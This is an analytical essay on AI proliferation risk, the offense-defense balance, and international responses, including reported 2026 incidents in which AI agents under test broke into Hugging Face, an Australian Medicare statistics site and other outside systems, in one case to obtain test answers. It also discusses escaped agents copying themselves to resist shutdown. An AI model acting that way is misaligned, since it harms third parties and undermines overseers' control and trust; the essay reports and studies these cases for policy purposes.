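The long absence of nuclear war is weaker evidence for Waltz than it looks. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% each year since the Soviet test of 1949, the world would still have had a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without one. *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, calls the debate unfair because a single disaster would vindicate Sagan, while Waltz must be right in every case.

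### Which of their premises hold for software?

Waltz's argument depends on several features of nuclear weapons that AI does not share. Everyone knows roughly what a warhead does to a city, but even AI developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. A government that underestimates a rival's AI has no reason to be cautious.

Old missiles also remain useful after newer ones appear. Waltz pointed out that the British battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete in 1906 because battleships fight one another. Missiles do not fight one another, so a state with old ones can still destroy a modern city. AI systems used in cyberattack and cyberdefence resemble battleships. A better defender may defeat an older attacker, so a country with last year's AI might not deter anyone.

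Deterrence, as Waltz describes it, works on states because they have territory and cities to lose. He doubted that even a radical government would risk an anonymous nuclear attack, because it could never be sure of staying unidentified. A few people with a downloaded model and rented chips have much less to fear from retaliation.

The speed of spread matters most. When Waltz wrote, seven states had acquired nuclear weapons in 35 years, and he welcomed the slow pace because it gave them time to learn. He also noted that unstable governments seldom start nuclear programmes, which take many years and a skilled staff. By contrast, thousands of people can download an open-weight model the day it appears, whether or not they can run it safely. Waltz opposed rapid spread even of nuclear weapons, so his argument offers little support for publishing the weights of a dangerous AI.

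One of his premises does carry over. A state can hide copies of its weights in many places, so no attacker could be sure of destroying them all. The data centres needed to run those copies at scale are much easier to find.

More of Sagan's argument applies to AI. AI laboratories are also organisations, with competing departments and managers who may prefer not to hear bad news. His claim that military officers tend to favour preventive war has no obvious equivalent in a software company. His point about money also needs changing, because a poor country cannot copy the safety devices on an American warhead for free, whereas anyone who downloads a model also gets any safety training its developer gave it. However, the new holder can remove that training and probably has no staff to monitor the system.

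### How risk adds up

Suppose each of *N* holders has a chance *p* of causing a disaster in a given year, and their disasters are independent. The chance of at least one disaster that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is 1%, this chance is 4.9% with five holders and 63% with 100. Adding years raises the chance in the same way as adding holders, so with five holders it reaches about 40% over ten years.

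Nobody knows the true value of *p*, and holders are neither independent nor equally dangerous. The table shows how much these simplifications matter.

| Assumption | 5 holders | 100 holders |
|---|---|---|
| Each holder has an independent 1% chance | 4.9% | 63% |
| Half of each holder's risk comes from a fault they all share | 3.0% | 40% |
| All of the risk comes from a shared fault | 1% | 1% |
| Five holders have a 1% chance and any others 0.01% | 4.9% | 5.8% |
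| Shared defences stop nine disasters in ten | 0.5% | 9.5% |

Holders that build on the same model share its faults. This makes a year with no disaster more likely, but it also makes the disasters larger. Suppose that an average of one in 100 holders' systems fails each year, whether the faults are independent or shared. If the faults are independent, the systems fail a few at a time, and the holders whose systems are still working can help. If all the risk comes from one shared fault, no systems fail in most years, but all 100 fail together about once a century.

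When holders differ in capability, their number can be almost irrelevant. If only the five strongest systems could cause a disaster on this scale, adding 95 weak ones barely changes the total risk. When holders differ in carefulness, a few reckless ones can account for most of the risk. If 95 holders each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster and five reckless ones each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one disaster is 46%. Without those five, it would be 9%. A government in that position should focus on finding the reckless holders and worry much less about the number of careful ones.

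Shared defences, such as better-protected power grids or rapid detection of rogue agents, stop one holder's mistake from becoming a disaster for everyone. They would have to stop about 95% of disasters to make 100 holders as safe as five undefended ones. That would be hard to achieve, and five holders with the same defences would be safer still.

These calculations leave out rivalry. Under them, five holders are safer than 100 even if the other 95 states fear the five enough to consider attacking them. They also keep *p* fixed, although a race between a few holders can raise it.

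### The unilateralist's curse

When more actors hold a technology, it can do more harm even if all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take some action alone. Each member makes an honest but imperfect estimate of the action's value and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, it will still be taken if even one member mistakenly judges it beneficial.

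For example, suppose several laboratories each consider publishing a model, and the true value of publication is −1. If their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each laboratory has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that publication is worthwhile. The chance that at least one publishes is about 50% with four laboratories and 97% with twenty. The outcome depends on the most optimistic laboratory, so a larger group is more likely to make this mistake, even though the average of its members' judgements is usually more accurate.

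One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who imported a few rabbits to Australia in 1859, believing they could do little harm. Another is *The Progressive*, an American magazine that worked out and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb. Only four governments are thought to have known the mechanism before then, and each had kept it secret.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should share what they know, defer to a vote or an institution, or demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In one version of their model, if only one person can act, that person should go ahead when the estimated value is above 0. If two people can each act, the threshold rises to 0.54, and with four it rises to 1. American microbiologists showed this kind of restraint in 1974, when they agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They kept to the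 agreement until a conference at Asilomar set safety rules the next year.

One objection is that some of the best decisions in history were unilateral. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful rebels better than unsuccessful ones. They also accept that where everyone already defers too much, the unilateralist's curse may do some good by offsetting that bias.

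Two online essays take the objection further. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse doesn't affect every group of agents, because agents who understand their situation can allow for it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop others from acting. This criticism has some merit. The same mathematics applies to vetoes, so if every government had to approve a useful safety measure, the most pessimistic could block it.

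Publishing a model's weights, though, can't be undone, while a laboratory that wrongly withholds them can still publish them later. That is a good reason to want more than one laboratory's approval before publication.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Some technologies might be so destructive that even a tiny share of reckless or malicious users would be too many. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

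Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have made an atomic bomb by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments might have banned nuclear physics, but the method would have leaked or somebody would have rediscovered it. Anyone who wanted to destroy a city could then have done so with metal, glass and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He attributes this difficulty to luck.

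Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation, he means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a loss of more than half the world's economic output that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary widely. A few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. If only one person in ten million were like this, there would be about 800 in a world of eight billion.

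Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The general remedy he describes would require real-time surveillance of everyone, much stronger world government, or both.

Such powers would be dangerous, because a government that could watch everybody could also crush all opposition, and supporters of diffusion fear that kind of dominance most. The hypothesis is also hard to test, since no number of harmless inventions can show that the urn contains no black ball. A dangerous invention may also arrive with its own defence. Bostrom allows for this, since in his account a period of vulnerability ends once people can afford adequate protection.

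Current AI is not an "easy nukes" technology, meaning one that lets individuals or small groups cause mass destruction with easily obtained materials, because running it on a large scale takes many scarce chips. But a self-improving AI could speed up research in every field and so produce new inventions much faster. Some of these might be that destructive and need no data centre.

Bostrom also suggests milder precautions for particular dangers. For example, instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes DNA, governments could have a few closely monitored companies provide DNA as a service. AI developers already do something similar when they sell access to a model without releasing its weights.

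### The case for diffusion

The political argument for spreading the technology is that a state need not fear domination if its rivals have nothing it lacks. African Futures and Innovation's *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* applies this argument to the United States and China. It points out that the only country to use nuclear weapons did so when no other country had them, and that the superpowers negotiated seriously about arms control only after both had large arsenals. It therefore welcomes China's progress in AI, which it considers necessary for any worldwide agreement.

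This is an argument for two holders, and the same article calls for an end to open-weight models because nobody can switch them off. The article also treats a seven-month gap as near parity. That was fair when progress was steady, but seven months could become a long lead if the leader's research sped up tenfold.

Other arguments apply when many more actors hold the technology: defenders get the same tools as attackers, more people look for faults, and no single company's mistake or bad judgement affects everybody. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that attempts to keep AI in few hands create single points of failure and are hard to enforce. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. They point out that a model cannot distinguish a salesman's request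 for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, but the recipient's email filter can still catch the fraud.

Resilience works best against small, repeated harms, such as email fraud and most cyberattacks, because people can learn from the first few. It helps less against a disaster that nobody could recover from. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will spread through the economy slowly enough for institutions to adapt, so their advice to build resilience is less convincing if automated research arrives in 2027.

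Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, takes a middle position in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that dangerous capabilities will spread, because any given level of capability keeps getting cheaper to reach. If training a model cost $300 million today and the cost fell threefold every year, training an equally capable model would cost about $1.2 million in five years. But some time passes between when a laboratory first reaches a capability and when almost anyone can have it. Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer and wants governments to use it to prepare, for example by protecting important software or screening orders for dangerous DNA.

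In her argument, containment has a more modest purpose, to gain time, and is worthwhile only if somebody uses that time. A six-month delay could prevent a great deal of harm if hospitals and power companies repair their software during it. Otherwise, it only postpones the harm.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Even if everyone gets better tools, the advantage may shift towards attackers or defenders. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled invasions and attacks on software. They found that when both sides invest more, the extra investment helps attackers at first and defenders later.

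A simplified example shows why. Suppose a program has ten undiscovered flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find the same share of them. Defenders repair every flaw they find. Attackers succeed if they find at least one flaw that defenders missed.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Chance that attackers have a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
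| 99% | 9.5% |

Software is most at risk when attackers and defenders both do a moderate amount of searching for flaws. If both search very little, attackers seldom find any, and if both search thoroughly, defenders have already repaired nearly every flaw that attackers find. AI could make the dangerous period in between short.

But defenders must also repair the flaws they find. If they find 99% of flaws but repair only 80% of those, the chance in the bottom row rises from 9.5% to 90%. Many organisations would do worse, especially those with old equipment or no security staff. The calculation also leaves out new flaws, which programmers and now AI systems add all the time.

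*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists many other advantages that attackers have. They need only one success, they choose whom to attack and when, and they don't have to keep a hospital or a bank running while they work. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that advances in AI may help attackers disproportionately, partly because the most capable systems are becoming more expensive to run. Higher running costs would hurt defenders if they had to check everything they own while an attacker could spend the same money on a single target.

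Better defences in one area also don't make every kind of conflict less likely. The essay *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* suggests that spreading supposedly defensive technologies would probably do little to stop great powers from using new weapons. A country that felt safe behind excellent defences might even be more willing to attack. For software, the most hopeful part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is that defenders eventually gain, but only after going through the stage shown in the middle of the table.

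### The PHP flaws of October 2026

An event in October 2026 came close to testing both sides of this argument. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on an estimated 70% of websites. The flaws let a stranger take control of a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that they had survived for years. AI helped researchers work out how an attacker could use the flaws and helped defenders test the repairs.

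News of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Several security companies saw attempts to exploit them before PHP released emergency updates on 21 October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*). Many organisations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, restricted access to their own sites as a precaution, and a worldwide rush to install the updates followed (Kerner, 2026, *PHP2Shell explained*).

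By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation. Another serious flaw was reported the same day, and it would not get an emergency repair (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*).

Supporters of wide access can fairly count this as a success. Outside researchers found flaws that PHP's own developers had missed, and the fixes came before any known disaster. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, and an attacker who had quietly used the flaws for years would not have announced it. But the absence of reported mass attacks is consistent with OpenAI's claim.

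The case gives less support for having many holders. OpenAI and Google do not release the weights of their strongest models, and the researchers needed only access to a model, not its weights. The best open-weight models were some months behind, so defenders may have had better tools than most attackers. This is roughly how Toner's buffer should work.

The leak shows how fragile such a buffer can be, because a secret that many people must share to repair a fault can get out through any one of them. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws...*, credits the researchers with the discovery but thinks the last stage went badly. PHP's popularity made matters worse, because a single fault exposed a large part of the web at once, like the shared fault in the earlier table. Five days without mass exploitation is a short time. Attackers can study an update to learn what it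 repairs, and AI makes this quicker, so any server that still lacks the update may be in more danger than before.

### Wars outside the great powers

Most writing on AI and war concerns the United States and China. If the technology spreads, militias, terrorists and smaller states will have it too. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) ask whether wars that are not between great powers, including civil wars, proxy wars and wars between smaller states, could matter nearly as much for catastrophic risk as a great-power war. They test three hypotheses.

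The first is that they think such wars probably make a great-power war more likely. Great powers may back opposing sides, as they did throughout the Cold War, and AI could leave them less time to calm a crisis. Smaller wars also let states test AI weapons, which speeds up the arms race. There were 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946.

Their basic model multiplies the rate of smaller wars by the chance that great powers get involved, the chance that the conflict escalates, and the chance that nobody calms it. They give no figures, but some invented ones show why the last factor matters. Suppose that great powers take opposite sides in 10% of 61 conflicts, that 5% of those begin to escalate in a given year, and that diplomats calm 95% of the crises. The yearly risk is then about 1.5%. If diplomats calmed only 90%, the risk would double.

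The second hypothesis, which the researchers also think likely, is that smaller wars increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. People in a war zone learn things they cannot get from a downloaded model, such as how to keep a weapon working when the enemy is trying to stop it. For example, Mexican cartel members reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn more about drones, although cartel drone attacks had begun to rise well before those reports, from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. This is an example of human skill spreading, and there is little evidence so far of AI capabilities spreading through war zones.

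The third hypothesis is that smaller wars make loss of control over AI more harmful. A government that is losing a war might deploy a system before testing it properly, or let AI replace officials who have fled or died. Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative of the three hypotheses and do not try to put it into a formula.

When the paper calls an effect likely, it means the effect's direction, not its size. It doesn't estimate the risk of great-power war directly, so it cannot compare that risk with the one it examines. All its conclusions also depend on smaller actors getting capable AI. The paper cannot show that this diffusion will happen, but it gives a reason to care if it does. It also weakens the idea that parity between the United States and China would be enough to keep the peace.

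### Do small holders catch up or fall further behind?

Self-improvement could give small holders expert researchers they could never have hired, but it would help large holders more because they can run many more of these researchers. If progress rises with the square root of computing power, a group with 1% of the leader's chips would need ten years for an advance that took the leader one. If progress is proportional to computing power, the same advance would take the group 100 years.

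Small holders that work alone would therefore fall further behind, but they can also copy other developers' models. If open-weight models continue to follow the frontier by some months, then in less than a year the group will be able to download what it would have needed ten years to invent. Its own attempts at self-improvement would add little beyond adapting the model to its particular purpose.

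Actors with weaker AI can still be dangerous as the leader pulls further ahead, because accidents and misuse depend more on absolute capability than on relative capability. If AI at a certain level can help someone make a dangerous virus, any group whose AI reaches that level poses that risk. Rivalry between states, by contrast, depends mostly on relative capability, so a country that falls far behind may lose its power to deter the leader even while its own AI improves.

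The leader's advantage would help protect everybody only if the leader used it to develop defences and then shared them. A system two generations ahead could find flaws in the world's software before weaker systems did, or design a vaccine against a virus that somebody else might make. The leader would have to use computing power for this work that could have gone towards extending its lead.

Faster research would also make Toner's buffer less protective, even if open-weight models stayed the same number of months behind. At ten times the old pace, nearly six years' worth of new capabilities would arrive during a seven-month buffer, and each might need its own defence. AI could write many of the software fixes in time, but people would still need months or years to install them in hospitals, test vaccines and pass laws.

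## What happens when an AI system breaks into computers abroad?

As more organisations run capable agents, more agents will escape, and some will end up on computers in other countries. The governments of those countries will then have to work out whether another state sent them. In 2026, agents from several laboratories broke into outsiders' computers. The known harm was small, but the cases show how slowly the facts can emerge.

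### The break-ins of 2026

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an unusually automated attacker had spent a weekend inside its systems. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the intruders were its own models. While taking a test of hacking ability, the models had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers and broken in to get them.

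The models took test solutions from a live database and got into four accounts on other online services. Hugging Face replaced passwords and access keys and advised its users to do the same (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI shut down and encrypted the unreleased prototype involved, and by late July its review had found no other break-in as serious (OpenAI, 2026). Booth calls the immediate consequences limited but warns that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

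Other laboratories then found that their models had also broken into outside systems (Ortutay, 2026, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*). Anthropic checked more than 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked. A contractor, Irregular, ran the tests for both Google and Meta, and attributed Meta's case to the same fault in the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Competing laboratories can therefore have the same accident because they share a supplier.

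The Australian case involved a government. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get private data from a public institute, then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages released to parliament.

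OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The message went to an address for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for a day and a half. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

The agent had read parts of the site's internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September and complained about the delay. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials as furious. The government set up a taskforce and now has a stronger case for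 the AI safety law it plans to introduce in 2027. Albanese criticized OpenAI, not the United States, Australia's closest military ally.

Transluce, a laboratory that evaluates AI systems, reported at the end of September that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. BNN Bloomberg's *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026) says the attempt failed, and Nichols (2026), in *“No indication” AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt*, identifies the target as Library and Archives Canada. It is still unclear whose agents were involved. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI agents targeted Canadian government website in failed hack attempt*, their tactics resembled those of agents that Transluce had traced to OpenAI, but Transluce would not confidently blame the company.

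Canadian officials found no indication that anyone had compromised government systems. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Statement regarding reported activity targeting Government of Canada websites* (2026) adds that public websites receive automated and potentially malicious requests all the time. An escaped agent's requests can easily go unnoticed among them.

### Security lapses or AI going its own way?

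Ortutay reports that critics of the industry blame many of these episodes on security lapses by the companies, and a good deal of evidence supports them. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure how well its models could hack, and an employee told Booth that the company did not monitor models under evaluation by default. Heidy Khlaaf, who has audited safety at nuclear plants, told Booth that OpenAI had not truly sealed off the test environment. Nuclear plants often keep high-risk systems physically disconnected from the internet.

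The models also showed no sign of pursuing a plan of their own. OpenAI describes them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

Poor security only partly explains why the models attacked strangers. Nobody told them to break into Hugging Face, and the agent in Australia had a research task, not a hacking test. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic judged its own models' behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, although Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they did.

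The two explanations are compatible. The companies left gaps in their security, and the models used those gaps to finish tasks people had set. Stricter isolation, like that OpenAI has since introduced for frontier training, should prevent many similar incidents. It will not help once a laboratory gives an agent internet access for ordinary work, because safety then depends on the agent leaving other people's systems alone.

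### Three programs that went too far

Software was spreading in ways its makers didn't intend long before AI agents existed. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that he meant to spread widely without disturbing anyone. It copied itself much faster than he expected and brought computers to a standstill. Morris and a friend sent anonymous instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late.

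Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, also spread beyond its target. It caused little harm elsewhere because its makers had programmed it to sabotage only a particular arrangement of equipment. They had also programmed it to stop spreading in June 2012.

Russian military intelligence released the NotPetya malware against organisations in Ukraine in June 2017, but it spread beyond them and destroyed data at companies around the world, including the Danish shipping line Maersk. It also hit Rosneft, Russia's own state oil company.

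| | Morris worm | Stuxnet | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who released it** | A student | Almost certainly the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it | Russian military intelligence |
| **Intended target** | Many computers, without disrupting them | An Iranian enrichment plant | Organisations in Ukraine |
| **Actual reach** | About 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet | About 100,000 computers in more than 150 countries | Companies in dozens of countries |
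| **Estimated cost** | $100,000 to $10 million | About 1,000 centrifuges, and mostly clean-up costs elsewhere | More than $10 billion |
| **Time to attribution** | Three days | Two years from discovery to detailed press reports | Nearly eight months to formal American and British statements |

Stuxnet and NotPetya both came from well-funded government programmes, so skill alone does not explain why one did more damage than the other. Stuxnet's makers reportedly tested it on real centrifuges and could predict fairly well what it would do on a stranger's computer. An AI laboratory can instruct an agent to leave other people's computers alone, but it cannot predict the agent's behaviour nearly as reliably.

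The victim may also decide who is responsible long before anyone else does. Ukraine's security service correctly accused Russia within a week of the NotPetya attack. In February 1998, intruders entered Pentagon networks while American officials were preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, and some of the officials wrongly suspected Iraq. Investigators eventually found two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had been helping them.

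### A crisis step by step

An intrusion would be much more dangerous between governments that already expect the worst of each other. Suppose China is holding large military exercises around Taiwan when an agent under test at an American laboratory escapes and enters the control network of a power company in Fujian, the Chinese province closest to the island. The company also supplies a naval base.

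When a power company's engineers find the intruder, they can disconnect the network, which may cause a blackout and destroy evidence, or watch the AI agent, which gives it more time to do damage. They trace the traffic to a rented server in a third country, from which they can learn little about who sent the agent.

In 2024 American agencies announced that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had positioned themselves inside American infrastructure so that they could disrupt it in a war. Chinese officials would presumably expect the United States to do the same, so if an AI agent whose developers had lost control of it were exploring a Chinese control network, they could mistake it for such an operation.

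Officials in Beijing must then estimate the chance that Washington sent the agent. Before they know how it behaved, they might put the chance at 10% in a quiet month but 80% during the exercises. Suppose the agent set off alarms and opened files of no military value, and that such clumsiness is four times as likely in an accident as in a deliberate operation. Suppose also that an early American warning, with enough detail to remove the agent, is ten times as likely after an accident.

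| What Chinese officials know | Chance of a deliberate attack, quiet month | Chance of a deliberate attack, during exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has entered the network | 10% | 80% |
| The intruder behaved clumsily | 3% | 50% |
| The United States also warned them first | 0.3% | 9% |

In a quiet month, the agent's clumsiness is almost enough to convince Chinese officials that the break-in was an accident. During the exercises, the same evidence leaves them evenly divided, and only a warning from the other government convinces them. That warning has to come before China complains, because after that a government that had ordered the break-in would also claim it was an accident.

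The laboratory cannot warn anyone until it notices the escape, and OpenAI may have taken nearly eight weeks to notice the Australian one. Even after noticing, a laboratory may prefer to stay silent. If disclosure would cost it $10 million in lost business and getting caught in a cover-up would cost $50 million, silence has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of discovery is below 20%. This calculation leaves out the harm from a confrontation between two nuclear powers, which would fall mostly on other people.

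If the laboratory does tell the US government, officials must decide whether to warn China. A warning would reveal a weakness that American intelligence might want to exploit. It would also invite China to demand the laboratory's records, or even the model, as proof that the escape was accidental. If officials stay silent, the secret lasts only until the Chinese engineers find the agent, and their silence then makes the accident look deliberate.

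China could respond to an intrusion with a private complaint, a public accusation or an attack on an American power company. If its leaders thought the intrusion was the start of a war, they might strike American forces first. Automated defences could cut the time for choosing a response from days to minutes.

In November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. This may help a little, but the two presidents could disagree about whether retaliation inside a power company's network counts as "major", and the agreement does not restrain an agent that has already escaped.

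### When is a state responsible for a company?

International law would give China no simple claim against the United States in this crisis. Under the main rules, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for its own organs, such as its armed forces, but it is generally responsible for private actors only if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control.

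Courts have applied this test strictly. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had armed, trained and financed the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. But the court did not hold the United States responsible for all the contras' abuses, because it had not controlled the particular operations. A private laboratory running its own test is much further from government control than the contras were.

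A state can also become responsible for a private act by adopting it afterwards. After students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible for the continuing occupation once the country's leaders had endorsed it, but did not treat the initial seizure as Iran's act. By analogy, if American intelligence kept using the access that an escaped AI agent had gained, the United States could become responsible for an intrusion it had not ordered.

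A government may also break international law by staying silent. In 1946, mines off the coast of Albania damaged two British destroyers and killed 44 sailors. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible without finding that it had laid the mines, because it must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships. A government that learned of an escaped agent and said nothing would be in a similar position. But states disagree about whether this duty binds them in computer networks. UN experts endorsed a version of it in 2015 only as a voluntary norm, and Britain and New Zealand have since doubted that it is binding in that setting.

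Space law is much clearer. Under a 1972 convention, the launching state must pay for any damage its space objects do on the ground, even if nobody was careless and even if a private company launched the object. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid Canada three million Canadian dollars. A similar rule for AI would give governments a financial reason to supervise their laboratories, and victims would not have to prove that a government ordered the break-in.

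Without such a rule, China could not lawfully take countermeasures against the United States for an accident that was not legally attributable to the US government. An intrusion that only read files would also fall far short of an armed attack, the threshold for using force in self-defence. Leaders might reject this reasoning if they doubted that the laboratory was really private. Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the NSA with offensive operations in 2026, and an outsider who finds an agent built on Claude cannot easily tell who it was working for.

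### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China agreed in September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, to create a communication channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

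Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, but that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to use it. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that American negotiators had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, insisted that the talks must not "drift toward global governance".

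A more precise agreement dates from 1971, when the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Covering unexplained incidents is useful because it requires a warning before anyone has established the cause. An AI agreement with the same wording would apply when a laboratory knew that its agent had reached a foreign network but did not yet know how or why.

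Little is known about how the new channel has worked since. In early November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still said the coming talks in Shenzhen would create it, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither its staffing nor what would follow an alert was public. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's report of Bessent's account of the results the next day covers human involvement in military decisions but does not mention the channel. Neither government has announced that the channel is operating or that anyone has used it.

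Even a working communication channel between governments helps only if someone answers. After an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

A warning must also reach the people who will act on it. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the message to the radar crews. OpenAI's email to Services Australia got stuck in a similar way, though the stakes were much lower.

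The governments can warn each other only about incidents they know of, and American companies have little legal duty to report them. Booth explains that laws in California and New York require disclosure only if an incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. It also sets lower thresholds for reporting, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that these apply only outside structured testing. The bill apparently would not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, even though its sponsors cited that incident as an example when they introduced the bill in July.

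Requiring companies to tell their government about any unauthorised entry into a foreign network within a day of finding it would improve the channel between governments more than another summit would. The government would not have to publish every case, so companies would have less to fear from reporting. Officials would receive many trivial reports and would have to decide which ones to pass on.

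### Could anyone recall an escaped system?

A warning is more useful if the owner can also stop the agent. This is fairly easy while the agent depends on a model running on its developer's servers, because the developer can switch the model off. An agent with its own copy of the weights could survive this, and would persist as long as it copied itself faster than defenders removed the copies.

Police have sometimes removed malware from computers in many countries at once. In 2021 they seized the servers that controlled Emotet, a large criminal network of infected computers, and used them to send an update that uninstalled the malware. This worked because the infected computers accepted commands from those servers. An agent that made its own decisions would not need such servers, and its copies might ignore a command to stop.

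If ordinary methods failed to remove the AI system, governments might consider more drastic measures. Michael Vermeer of RAND examined three in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) and found serious problems with all of them.

One response is to release a second AI that hunts the escaped system or takes over the computers it needs. This would probably do the least damage if it worked, but the second AI would have to enter millions of machines without their owners' permission and might itself get out of control. Somebody tried something similar in 2003 by releasing Welchia, a worm that removed another worm, Blaster, and repaired the flaw Blaster had used. Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted the US Navy's network. A government that released a second AI would also be breaking into foreign computers, which other states could mistake for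 an attack.

Governments could instead shut down all or much of the internet to stop copies of the AI from spreading and communicating. The internet has no central switch, so thousands of network operators in many countries would have to cooperate. Copies already running on local machines would survive. Hospitals, banks and power companies would lose connections they depend on, and defenders would find it harder to send out fixes.

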